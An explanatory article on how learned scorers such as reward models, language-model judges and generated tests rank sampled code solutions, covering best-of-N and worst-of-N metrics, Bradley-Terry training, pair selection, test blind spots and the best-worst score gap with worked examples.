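# How well learned scorers rank sampled code solutions

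## Sampling, scoring and testing candidate programs

A language model writes a program one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a list of likely continuations, so attempts at the same problem usually differ, and some work while others fail. Developers therefore have the model make ten or a hundred attempts and keep the best one, but they then need a way to tell which one is best.

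A scorer gives each candidate program a number meant to rise with the program's correctness, and the user receives the program with the highest number. Many scorers are neural networks that rate a program from its text without running it. Their ratings can be wrong, so researchers measure their accuracy by running the same programs against unit tests, which feed a program a fixed input and compare its output with the known right answer.

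### From samples to a check on the scorer

For each problem, a model first samples N programs, called *candidates*, which together make up the problem's *pool*. A scorer is only useful if the candidates differ, so researchers raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 with a hundred.

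The scorer then rates every candidate without access to the tests that will check it. Separately, a computer runs every candidate on those tests, called the *reference tests*, and labels it pass or fail. The last step is to compare the ratings with the labels. A good scorer tends to rank passing candidates above failing ones.

A program must pass every test to count as a pass, so one that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same label as one that crashes at once. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, defend this strict rule because code that fails on an edge case is still incorrect, and because the share of tests passed depends partly on how many tests happen to cover each kind of mistake. Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, instead rank candidates by the share of tests passed, because they consider pass/fail too coarse for some kinds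 of training. They pick up to five programs per problem, ranging from ones that fail nearly every test to ones that pass them all, and check whether a scorer ranks the best one first and the worst one last. The pass/fail label is more common and keeps the arithmetic simple.

### A pool of eight

Suppose a model writes eight candidates for one problem. A scorer sorts them from highest to lowest, and the reference tests give these results:

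| Place in the scorer's order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tests | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The *base pass rate* is the share of the pool that passes, here 4 of 8, or 50%. A candidate picked at random has the same chance of passing. The scorer's top choice passes and its bottom choice fails, as hoped.

A random ordering of these eight candidates would often do as well, though. It would put a passing program first with probability 4/8 and then a failing one last with probability 4/7, so about 29% (2/7) of random orderings do both. The scorer also ranks a failing program second and a passing one seventh. One pool is weak evidence of how well a scorer ranks, so researchers average over hundreds of problems.

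Averaged in that way, *best-of-N* is the share of problems on which the highest-scored of N candidates passes, and *worst-of-N* is the same share for the lowest-scored candidate. A useful scorer produces a gap between the two, whereas random scoring leaves both at the base pass rate, apart from noise. *Top-1 error* is the share of problems on which the highest-scored candidate fails, so it equals one minus best-of-N. *Coverage* is the share of problems whose pool contains at least one passing candidate. No selection method can exceed coverage, because a scorer can only choose among the programs the model wrote.

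Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B write 16 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. Choosing a patch at random solved 39.6% of the problems, and coverage was 65.6%, so a scorer could add at most 26 points. The best scorer in the comparison reached 54.2%, a little over half of that possible gain. Its top-1 error was therefore 45.8%, but 34.4 points of that error came from problems on which all 16 patches failed and no scorer could have helped.

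Best-of-N depends only on the order of the candidates. A developer who instead wants to accept or reject each program needs a cut-off, accepting everything above it and rejecting the rest. The *false-pass rate* is the share of incorrect candidates accepted. In the pool of eight, a cut-off just below fourth place lets through one of the four incorrect programs, a false-pass rate of 25%. Moving the cut-off to just below sixth place lets through three of the four, or 75%.

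The false-pass rate means little without the share of correct programs that the scorer rejects, because a scorer that rejects everything has a false-pass rate of zero. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that one model accepted almost no buggy code on two benchmarks when the prompt asked for an explanation as well as a verdict, but it also rejected correct code more often. With the first cut-off in the pool of eight, the scorer rejects one of the four correct programs, the one in seventh place.

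### Why not just run the tests?

A scorer adds little when a complete set of tests exists, because one can run the candidates and keep one that passes. Most programming does not come with such a set. Chen and colleagues gave the example of autocomplete in a code editor. The user types a prompt and expects one suggestion, and nobody has written tests for a function that does not exist yet. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise thought it unrealistic to expect users to supply tests for every problem they want solved.

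Large software projects do have tests, but often not the right ones. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, note that the tests attached to real bug reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site, are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the bug in question. A test that demands one particular way of fixing a problem will fail a perfectly sound alternative. (Faulty tests also distort the check on a scorer, since they put wrong labels on its candidates.)

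Saving time is the other common argument for using learned scorers, and it is only partly right because they can also be less accurate. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured how many programs per second each method could process on CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems. Running the full tests processed 2.95 programs per second, while a learned scorer with 1.5 billion parameters processed 22.53 on hardware that cost about the same to rent. However, the learned scorer's top choice out of 64 programs was correct 6.34% of the time, compared with 20.69% for the full tests.

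Running only the first ten tests and choosing the most common program among those that passed was both faster and more accurate than using the scorer. This method processed 120.93 programs per second and chose correctly 17.12% of the time. A learned scorer therefore has a speed advantage mainly where even a few tests are slow to run, for instance because each run needs its own container and a fresh installation of the project. Where a few quick tests are available, it makes sense to run them first.

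Running model-written programs safely takes extra work because they may delete files or contact other machines, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own firewall rules, for running their candidates.

Researchers can check a scorer only on problems that have good tests, but the scorer is most valuable on problems that have none. A good result on the first kind of problem applies to the second only to the extent that the problems, and the candidate programs written for them, are similar.

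### Two starting points in 2021

The practice of ranking sampled programs took shape with the Codex paper (Chen et al., 2021). Codex was an OpenAI model for writing Python, and a version of it powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The paper also introduced HumanEval, a benchmark still in use, which has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

Codex's ranking method needed no second model. Codex assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the average logarithm of these probabilities over the whole program measures how likely the tokens were under the model. Choosing the candidate with the highest average out of 100 solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample. Choosing by the sum of the logarithms instead could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Each extra token lowers the sum, so it tends to favour short programs whether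 or not they work.

The learned scorer came from work on math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and had a second model, the verifier, rate them. They trained the verifier on solutions labeled right or wrong by their final answer. Returning the solution it rated highest improved results about as much as making the original model thirty times larger. Orlanski and colleagues cite this success as their reason for building code scorers from language models.

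Later work uses the same reference points as the Codex paper. For example, *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) compares its ranking methods with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the pass rate of a single sample, and the ceiling is the share of problems that at least one of ten samples solves.

### Reward models, judges and generated tests

A *reward model* is a trained neural network that takes in a problem and a candidate and returns one number, the score, without running the candidate. In *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the score can be any real number and has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other candidates. Shum and colleagues instead train their model to answer YES or NO to whether a piece of work solves the task. The score is the probability of YES divided by the sum of the probabilities of YES and NO, so if the model gives YES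 a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. Using this scorer to choose among Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified it solved from 67.0% to 74.6%. Reward models are attractive because they score each candidate in a single pass through the network, however many tests the problem might have needed.

A *judge* is a language model instructed to assess the candidates, and it usually writes out some reasoning before its verdict. The simplest method is to show it one program at a time and ask for a score, say from one to five. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tried this on pairs containing one correct and one incorrect program, and about half of the pairs tied, leaving no way to choose between the two programs. Showing the judge both programs together worked better, but the order of presentation shifted some judges' accuracy by up to 14%,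 so the researchers ran every pair twice with the positions swapped. Comparing pairs also takes many comparisons, since a pool of eight contains 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if each pair appears in both orders. Jiao and colleagues reduce this number by giving the judge four candidates at once and asking for a full ranking. The winning method in the SWE-bench Verified experiment used a more elaborate judge, in which one model explored the project and wrote a checklist for a good fix, and another marked each patch against each item on it.

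*Generated tests* allow candidates to be run when a problem's own tests are missing. A language model writes the tests, each one an input with the output it expects, and the candidates run on them. Some of these tests will be wrong, so counting passes alone is risky. The CodeT method of Chen and colleagues instead groups together the candidates that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by the number of candidates in it times the number of tests they pass. In their toy example, which asks for the square of a number, two candidates that pass the same three tests score 6 and beat a lone candidate that passes four tests and scores 4. On HumanEval this method raised one Codex model from 47.0% to 65.8%. It relies on incorrect programs rarely agreeing with one another. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, point out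 that this can fail because a model that misreads the problem may write the same wrong program many times. Using generated tests is also slow. With eight candidates and eight tests per problem, Zhu and colleagues timed one such method at 3.20 seconds a problem, compared with 0.31 for their reward model.

Comparisons between judges and generated tests have had mixed results. Cho and colleagues tried both on the same pools of ten candidates, written by seven models for two benchmarks. CodeT, which uses generated tests, beat random choice in all fourteen cases, though sometimes only narrowly, while the judge did worse than random in five. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, by contrast, selecting with a plain judge solved 50.2% of tasks and selecting with generated tests solved 49.0%. A likely reason is that Cho and colleagues had each model judge its own candidates,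 and none had more than about 20 billion parameters, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the work of a much weaker model. The tasks also differed. Tests are far easier to write for a short function than for a repair to a large project, where they must run in the project's own environment to distinguish between patches.

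## How scorers learn to judge code

A reward model learns to score programs from examples of good and bad ones. For code, these examples are easy to produce, because a computer can run many programs and record whether each one worked. Once trained, the model scores a program without running it.

### From test results to pairs

Training usually starts from a large collection of programming problems with tests. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, found the existing collections too small, so they built their own from about 124,000 Python questions in public datasets. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question as a clear exercise and write around 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so they had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solve each question and deleted every test that its solution failed. They also dropped any question with fewer than five tests left,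 which left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests.

They then sampled 16 programs for each question from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, ran them, and recorded each program's pass rate (the share of tests it passed). They used these results to pair better programs with worse ones for the same question. About 46,600 questions produced at least one usable pair, for a total of roughly 300,000 pairs.

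The scorer began as a copy of the model that had written the programs. A language model's last layer normally turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. Zeng and colleagues instead fed the state at the program's last token into a layer that returns a single number. This number was meaningless at first, but training adjusted the whole network, one batch of pairs at a time, until the better program in a pair tended to get the higher number.

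### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a loss, a quantity that is large when the scorer is wrong and that each adjustment tries to reduce. The usual loss for pairs goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(better) and r(worse) are the two scores, the model's probability that the first program is the better one is

P = sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

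and the loss is −log P.

Suppose the scorer starts by giving the better program 0.4 and the worse one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so P is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Training pushes the first score up and the second down, each with a strength of 1 − P, here 0.69. If the two scores are swapped, the difference becomes 0.8, P rises to 0.69, the loss falls to 0.37 and the push weakens to 0.31. At a difference of 3, the loss and the push are both about 0.05. Pairs the scorer already gets right by a wide margin therefore have little further effect, and most of the adjustment comes from pairs it still gets wrong.

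The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. The scorer can therefore add a different constant for every problem without any penalty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that these constants never change a ranking within one problem or a best-of-N choice, but they can change comparisons of scores across problems.

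A scorer might give the correct program 6 and the incorrect one 4 on one problem, and 1 and −1 on another. It ranks both pairs properly, but no single cut-off accepts both correct programs and rejects both incorrect ones, because the incorrect program on the first problem outscores the correct program on the second. A scorer can therefore be excellent at best-of-N and still have a bad false-pass rate at any fixed cut-off.

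In an experiment on chat responses, the constants evidently carried some information about which prompts had good responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to score responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each model, they kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores across all prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the model's average score on a separate set of responses to that prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The experiment didn't test programs, and the loss doesn't guarantee that a code scorer's constants will be equally informative.

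A developer who needs scores that are comparable across problems can change the training. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) adds a penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which keeps scores from growing large and pulls the midpoint of each pair toward zero. The developer can also train on pairs that span problems. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. Pairing a correct program for one problem with an incorrect program for another would link the two problems' scales. The code scorers described here all learn from pairs within a problem, which suits choosing among candidates.

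### Which programs make a pair

With 16 programs for a question there are 120 possible pairs, and many of them teach little or mislead. Zeng and colleagues kept a pair only if it met three conditions, where s is a program's pass rate:

- s(better) > 0.8
- s(worse) > 0
- s(better) > s(worse) + 0.4

They required a wide gap because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is more correct. They excluded programs that passed nothing because many had failed over a small syntax error or a missing Python package. Orlanski and colleagues used up to six pairs per problem. They also removed programs with syntax errors, since the model might have hit its length limit before finishing.

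CodeScaler, the reward model of Zhu and colleagues, follows a simpler rule. A program that passes every test counts as better, and a program that fails any test counts as worse. The two rules often disagree:

| Pass rates of the two programs | AceCoder rule | CodeScaler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | pair | pair |
| 90% and 40% | pair | no pair, since both fail |
| 100% and 90% | no pair | pair |
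| 100% and 0% | no pair | pair |

The third row matters most. No program passes more than 100% of its tests, so the worse program in an AceCoder pair always passes fewer than 60%. An incorrect program with one small bug can never be the worse program if it passes more tests than that, and above 80% it can even be the better one. As a result, no pair directly trains the scorer to tell such a program from a correct one. This is a weakness because strong models often make subtle mistakes, as Jiang and colleagues observe.

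The AceCoder scorers were still useful. Zeng and colleagues had them choose among 32 programs per problem and averaged the results over four families of benchmarks. With the larger, 32-billion-parameter scorer, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 40.9% to 49.6% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 55.2% to 59.6%. These gains of 8.7 and 4.4 points are somewhat smaller than the 10 and 5 in the paper's abstract.

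These gains are measured against greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next token and so writes just one program. Greedy decoding is a harder baseline than the base pass rate, which is how often a random sample is correct. That rate was 36.4% for Llama and 51.0% for Qwen, and the gains over it are 13.2 and 8.6 points. The scorer helped least where the model was already strong. On HumanEval, Qwen's greedy program was correct 91.5% of the time and the scorer's choice 90.2%.

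Training on code clearly helped scorers choose better programs. In choosing among 16 of Llama's programs, AceCoder's smaller scorer reached 47.7%, while three general-purpose reward models that ranked near the top of a popular benchmark reached between 37.3% and 42.5%. The weakest of the three did worse than greedy decoding.

### CodeScaler's recipe

Zhu and colleagues started with 24,000 problems whose tests had already been checked against official solutions. They collected eight candidate programs per problem from Qwen3-8B-Base while it was going through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful outputs more likely. The model improved over the 250 training steps, so its programs varied widely in quality. The researchers discarded candidates from the first 100 steps and ended up with 52,574 pairs.

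They then added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to some other problem, augmenting about 30% of the data. To rank these pairs correctly, a scorer has to check the programs against the problem statement rather than rate only how tidy or plausible the code looks. Both programs in a pair still get their scores for the same problem, so these pairs do not make scores comparable across problems. The team started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing general-purpose reward model, so CodeScaler's results also reflect that model's earlier training.

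To test the strict pass/fail rule, Zhu and colleagues trained a second version that counted any program with a pass rate above 70% as correct. When choosing among eight candidates, the strict version averaged 42.88% over four benchmarks and the looser version 42.41%. They argue that the looser labels add noise to the training, because tests rarely cover everything and a program with a high pass rate may contain further errors.

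This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The strict version scored higher on all four benchmarks, but only by 0.05 to 0.94 points, and the paper gives no error bars. Elsewhere the paper reports a best-of-eight average of 44.15% for the same-sized CodeScaler. This appears to be the same quantity measured in the experiment, yet the two reported values differ by more than the results of the two labeling rules do. The experiment also did not test AceCoder's exact rule, which has a higher threshold and a minimum gap. At most, it suggests that partial credit is unnecessary, since the scorer learned at least as well from full passes alone.

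Pairs can also be collected without tests. Paul and colleagues took many of theirs from GitHub, where a commit that fixes a bug supplies a worse program (the old version) and a better one (the new version). They used several language models to confirm that each commit had a single clear purpose. This method brings in code that is hard to run in isolation. In their evaluation, most existing reward models did noticeably worse on pairs from commits than on pairs from programming contests, the usual source of problems that come with tests.

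Incorrect examples can also be made by planting a bug in a working program. The edit may leave traces, such as a comment that mentions the error, and the scorer may learn to spot those instead of the bug. One of the datasets used in *RightDiff* (2026), which trains a judge, has such comments removed for this reason.

### Learning from single programs

Early code scorers learned from individual programs rather than pairs. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 programs per problem, ran them, and trained a small network of 125 million parameters to classify each program on its own. A program's score was the probability the network gave to the class "correct".

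Inala and colleagues' new idea was to use more of the information from a failed run. A plain label only marks a program as wrong, while the error message also shows whether it crashed or ran to the end and gave the wrong output. They called these execution errors and intent errors, and divided them into ten kinds of crash (such as an undefined variable or a list index out of range) and nine kinds of wrong output. One version of the ranker also had to predict the line where the crash happened.

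Rankers trained only on correct/wrong labels did clearly worse than those trained to distinguish types of error, especially on programs from smaller models. There were between five and forty wrong programs for every correct one, and the researchers suggest that the harder task of classifying errors kept the network from learning crude shortcuts. For Codex, the best version used three classes: correct, execution error and intent error.

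Choosing one of Codex's 100 programs with the ranker gave these results, with the base pass rate for comparison:

| Problem set | Random program passes | Ranker's choice passes |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, validation | 26% | 39.6% |
| APPS, test | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| HumanEval | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| MBPP | 36.4% | 41.8% |

The first row looks best partly because the validation set contained only problems that Codex had solved at least once in 100 tries. On the APPS test set, coverage was 24.1%, and the ranker found a correct program for only a small share of the covered problems. It was also much better at avoiding crashes than wrong answers. On MBPP, the share of chosen programs that ran without an error rose from 74.8% to 93.2%, while the share that were correct rose by only about five percentage points. The cause of a crash is often visible in the code, such as an undefined variable, but to recognise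 a wrong output the ranker must in effect work out what the program computes.

*Smaller Models, Smarter Rewards* (Groeneveld, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of learning from single programs. Suppose a model writes 36 programs for a hard problem and 32 of them fail. A scorer can recognize from the problem statement alone that the problem is hard, predict failure for every program, and be right 32 times out of 36 without learning to judge whether the code works.

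The researchers tested for this by repeating the rarer kind of program until each problem had equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Their smaller scorer, trained on the original unbalanced data, was 66.0% accurate on unbalanced test data but only 51.9% accurate on balanced test data, barely better than chance. Balancing the training data as well raised accuracy on the balanced test data to 55.3%. Balanced training made little difference when the larger scorer chose the best of three programs. Its choice was correct 55% of the time with balanced training and 54% without, compared with 45% for a random choice.

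Training on pairs of programs for the same problem prevents a scorer from lowering its loss by responding only to the question. Such a scorer gives both programs the same score, so its loss stays at 0.69, the value for assigning each program a 50% chance of being better. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any effect of the problem's difficulty that is common to both cancels out. For the same reason, raw scores have no common scale across problems.

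### How a judge differs

A judge reads the candidates and writes its verdict. Many judges are ordinary language models with no special training for the task. In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to write their own solution first and then compare the two candidates with it.

Developers can also train a judge. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) have the judge compare two to five candidates, reason in text and pick one, and they reward it if its pick is the one that passes all the tests. *RightDiff* trains its judge in two stages, first on 50,000 worked comparisons and then by reinforcement learning on 5,000 more pairs. For the second stage, the researchers chose pairs that the judge had got right between two and six times out of eight, because it would have learned little from pairs it always or never got right.

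Which kind of scorer is more accurate depends heavily on the test. On the pairs of Jiang and colleagues, where guessing scores 50%, AceCoder's smaller reward model picked the correct program 54.0% of the time, compared with 71.2% for Qwen3-8B acting as a judge and 82.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. On the correctness pairs of Paul and colleagues, the reward model did better, scoring 82.5% against 52.9% for R3-Qwen3-8B, which reasons before giving a score.

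Jiang and colleagues showed the judge both programs at once, while Paul and colleagues had each program scored alone. Paul and colleagues attribute their result to the coarseness of scores written as text, which often tie, whereas a reward model's decimal scores almost never do. Jiang and colleagues also took their pairs from strong models, whose errors are harder to spot. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) likewise describes judges' decisions about code as sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt wording.

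### Blind spots in the tests

A scorer trained on test results can learn to prefer code with bugs that the tests miss. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list might start its running maximum at zero, so it wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative. If no test contains such a list, the program passes every test and counts as correct in the training data. No training pair then ranks it below a correct solution, and it may well be ranked above programs that fail the tests.

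To clean AceCoder's tests, the researchers deleted every test that one model's solution failed. If that solution mishandled negative numbers, the deletion would remove the tests that could have exposed the mistake. The cleaning still raised the average for the best of 16 programs by 2.5 points with Llama and 1.0 point with Qwen. But with Qwen, the result on HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more and harder tests, fell from 86.0% to 82.9%.

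Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of CodeScaler on problems with machine-written tests, and it was less useful as a reward for training other models. The problems were different too, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

A scorer does not inherit every gap in its training data. It starts as a language model already trained on a lot of code, and the tests for one problem may catch a kind of bug that the tests for another miss. Orlanski and colleagues removed programs with syntax errors from their training data, but their scorer still ranked such programs low, at about 97th out of 128 on average.

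The tests used to check a scorer should come from a different source than the tests used to train it. If neither set includes lists of negative numbers, the scorer can give the top rank to a program that fails on them, and the check will count this as a success. Stricter tests make this less likely, and AceCoder's results hold up under them. With Llama and the larger scorer, the program it ranked first out of 32 beat greedy decoding by 12.8 points on HumanEval and 14.0 points on the stricter HumanEval Plus.

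## What the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored program measures

One way to check a scorer is to compare the programs it ranks highest and lowest. The "score gap" between them can mean the difference in the scorer's own numbers, such as 8.5 when the top program scores 6.0 and the bottom one −2.5. It can also mean how much more often the top program passes the reference tests than the bottom one does. Only the difference in test results is evidence that the scorer is right.

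### Score differences need labels

A scorer that ignored the code and assigned random scores would still show a gap between its highest- and lowest-scored programs, and the gap would grow on average with the number of programs. If the scores were drawn from a bell curve, the gap would average about 2.8 standard deviations for eight programs and about 3.5 for 16. The gap also depends on the scorer's units, which are arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap ten times as wide without changing the ranking, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-of-N pass rate depends on the scores only through their ranks.

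The spread of the scores was also tested as a warning sign for cases where choosing among fewer candidates gave reliably better results than choosing among all 32. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, the spread predicted these cases no better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.355, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Rank accuracy, which uses correctness labels, reached an AUC of 0.972.

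The scores become informative once the candidates are labeled correct or incorrect. The *score separation* is the average score of the correct candidates minus that of the incorrect ones, often expressed in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a separation of 1.19 standard deviations means a correct candidate outscores an incorrect one 80% of the time. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so it is safer to count test results directly.

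*The Verification Horizon* (2026) tests an evaluator of coding agents on 104 long programming tasks. It measures how often the evaluator's top choice is the attempt with the best unit-test score. It also measures regret, which is the best available test score minus the test score of the top choice. With pass/fail labels, average regret equals coverage minus best-of-N.

The *best-worst gap* compares a scorer's top choice with its bottom one. For each problem, the scorer ranks N candidates. The problem counts +1 if the top candidate passes and the bottom one fails, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if both pass or both fail. The gap is the average over all problems, which equals best-of-N minus worst-of-N. It is negative for a scorer that tends to rank failing programs above passing ones.

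### The gap with two candidates

The case N = 2 has a short exact formula. It needs two numbers. One is the base pass rate p. The other is the *within-problem AUC*, written A, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one for the same problem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, use this definition for programs ranked by generated tests, and count a tie as half a win. A is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. (AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve, called the ROC curve, plots the share of correct candidates a scorer accepts against the share of incorrect ones it accepts as the cut-off moves.)

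Draw two candidates independently. Three things can happen:

- Both pass, with probability p². The top and bottom choices both pass, and the problem adds 0.
- Both fail, with probability (1 − p)². The problem again adds 0.
- One passes and one fails, with probability 2p(1 − p). The scorer ranks them correctly with probability A, which adds +1, and wrongly with probability 1 − A, which adds −1.

The average contribution of a mixed pair is A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1, so

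gap = 2p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

A scorer with A = 0.8 has a gap of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on problems where half the candidates pass, but only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.057 on problems where 5% pass. The scorer is equally good at telling a correct program from an incorrect one in both cases, but on the hard problems it rarely has one of each to compare. The gap is also 0.057 on very easy problems, where 95% pass. A small gap can therefore come from a poor scorer or from problems that are too hard or too easy.

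*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the pass rate of the higher-scored of two programs as p² + 2p(1 − p)A. Subtracting p gives the improvement over a single sample, p(1 − p)(2A − 1), which is half the gap. With two programs, the higher-scored one's pass rate is therefore as far above p as the lower-scored one's is below it, but this symmetry does not hold for larger N.

We can check this on the earlier pool of eight programs, where those in places 1, 3, 4 and 7 pass and those in places 2, 5, 6 and 8 fail. This gives 16 pairs of one passing and one failing program. The first-place program outranks all four failing ones, the third- and fourth-place programs outrank three each, and the seventh-place program outranks one. The passing program ranks higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, so A = 0.6875.

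With p = 0.5, the formula gives a gap of 0.1875, but it assumes two independent draws. A researcher with a fixed pool picks two different programs from it, and there are 28 such pairs. The passing program ranks higher in 11 of them and the failing one in 5, while in the other 12 both programs pass or both fail. The exact gap is therefore (11 − 5)/28, or 0.214. It is slightly larger because two different programs from a half-and-half pool are more likely to include one that passes and one that fails (16/28) than two independent draws are (1/2).

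### More candidates and the ceiling

The gap usually grows with N, even though the scorer stays the same. Gui and colleagues give the exact calculation for a fixed pool. With K programs in the pool, the one ranked j-th from the bottom is the highest-scored of N random picks with probability C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the passing programs gives best-of-N, and the same calculation from the other end gives worst-of-N. For the pool of eight:

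| Programs drawn | Best-of-N | Worst-of-N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The last row looks perfect even though the scorer gets 5 of 16 pairs wrong. With all eight programs, only the first and last places count, so the failing program in second place has no effect. The row for N = 2 is a steadier measure of ranking because it uses every pair in the pool. The row for N = 8 is closer to what a user would get from sampling eight programs, but one pool provides only a single noisy observation of it. Tied scores need care at every N, so Gui and colleagues average the results within each tied block to ensure that the programs' storage order doesn't affect them.

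Even a perfect scorer cannot always produce a gap of 1. When all N candidates pass or all N fail, the top and bottom choices have the same result. For independent draws this happens with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N, so the largest possible gap is

ceiling = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N.

| Base pass rate | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
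| 5% or 95% | 0.095 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

The gap is worth reporting both raw and as a share of this ceiling. At N = 2 the ceiling is 2p(1 − p), so the share is exactly 2A − 1. The scorer with A = 0.8 reaches 60% of the ceiling on both the medium and the hard problems, although its raw gaps were 0.30 and 0.057 respectively.

The ceiling has to be calculated from each problem's own pass rate, then averaged across problems. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 95% and half have 5%. The overall pass rate of 50% would give a ceiling of 0.50 for two candidates, but the true ceiling is 0.095. Measured against 0.50, a perfect scorer would appear to reach only 19% of what was possible. When a researcher always ranks the whole pool, the ceiling is the share of problems with at least one passing and one failing candidate.

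### Equal gaps from opposite scorers

The gap combines a scorer's success at finding good programs with its success at finding bad ones, but a user who runs only the top choice benefits from only the first. Two hypothetical scorers, each ranking candidates of which half are correct, show how much this can matter.

Scorers X and Y each give only two scores, one low and one high, and break ties at random. X gives the low score to one fifth of all candidates, all of them incorrect, and the high score to the rest. Y gives the high score to one fifth, all of them correct, and the low score to the rest.

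When N is very large, X's lowest-scored program always fails. Its highest-scored program is a random pick from the other 80% of candidates. Of these, 50 in 80 are correct, so the pick passes 62.5% of the time. Y's highest-scored program always passes. Its lowest-scored program is a random pick from the other 80% of candidates, of which 30 in 80 are correct, so it passes 37.5% of the time. The gap is 0.625 for both scorers, but the top-1 error is 37.5% for X and zero for Y.

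| N | X: best / worst | Y: best / worst | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 62.5% / 10.5% | 89.5% / 37.5% | 0.52 |
| Very large | 62.5% / 0% | 100% / 37.5% | 0.625 |

The two gaps are equal at every N, and A is 0.7 for both scorers. With two candidates, the scorers are indistinguishable on these figures.

A formula for general N explains why. For any candidate, let u be the share of all candidates that score below it. An incorrect candidate ends up on top only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N − 1). Any of the N candidates could be the one on top, and each is incorrect with probability 1 − p, so

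top-1 error = N(1 − p) × the average of u^(N − 1) over incorrect candidates.

Dorner and colleagues prove an equivalent result, written as an integral over the ROC curve. Turning the ranking upside down gives

worst-of-N = Np × the average of (1 − u)^(N − 1) over correct candidates.

At N = 2, the top-1 error depends only on the average u of the incorrect candidates, which p and A determine. At N = 64, the exponent is 63, so an incorrect candidate near the very top contributes a lot, while one halfway up the ranking contributes almost nothing. X has many incorrect candidates near the top, and Y has none. AUC weights every part of the ranking equally, but best-of-N with many candidates depends on how the pass rate changes close to the top.

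Dorner and colleagues also prove that, unless one knows more about the scorer, its results at small N put almost no limit on its results at large N. They saw a milder version of this in practice. On one grade-school math question, several language models scoring the same model's answers did almost equally well up to N = 3, but their results differed more after that. Across all the questions, a scorer built on Qwen3-4B matched one built on the larger Qwen3-32B when there were few samples and fell behind when there were many. These were math answers, but the proof applies to any task where answers are right or wrong, including programming.

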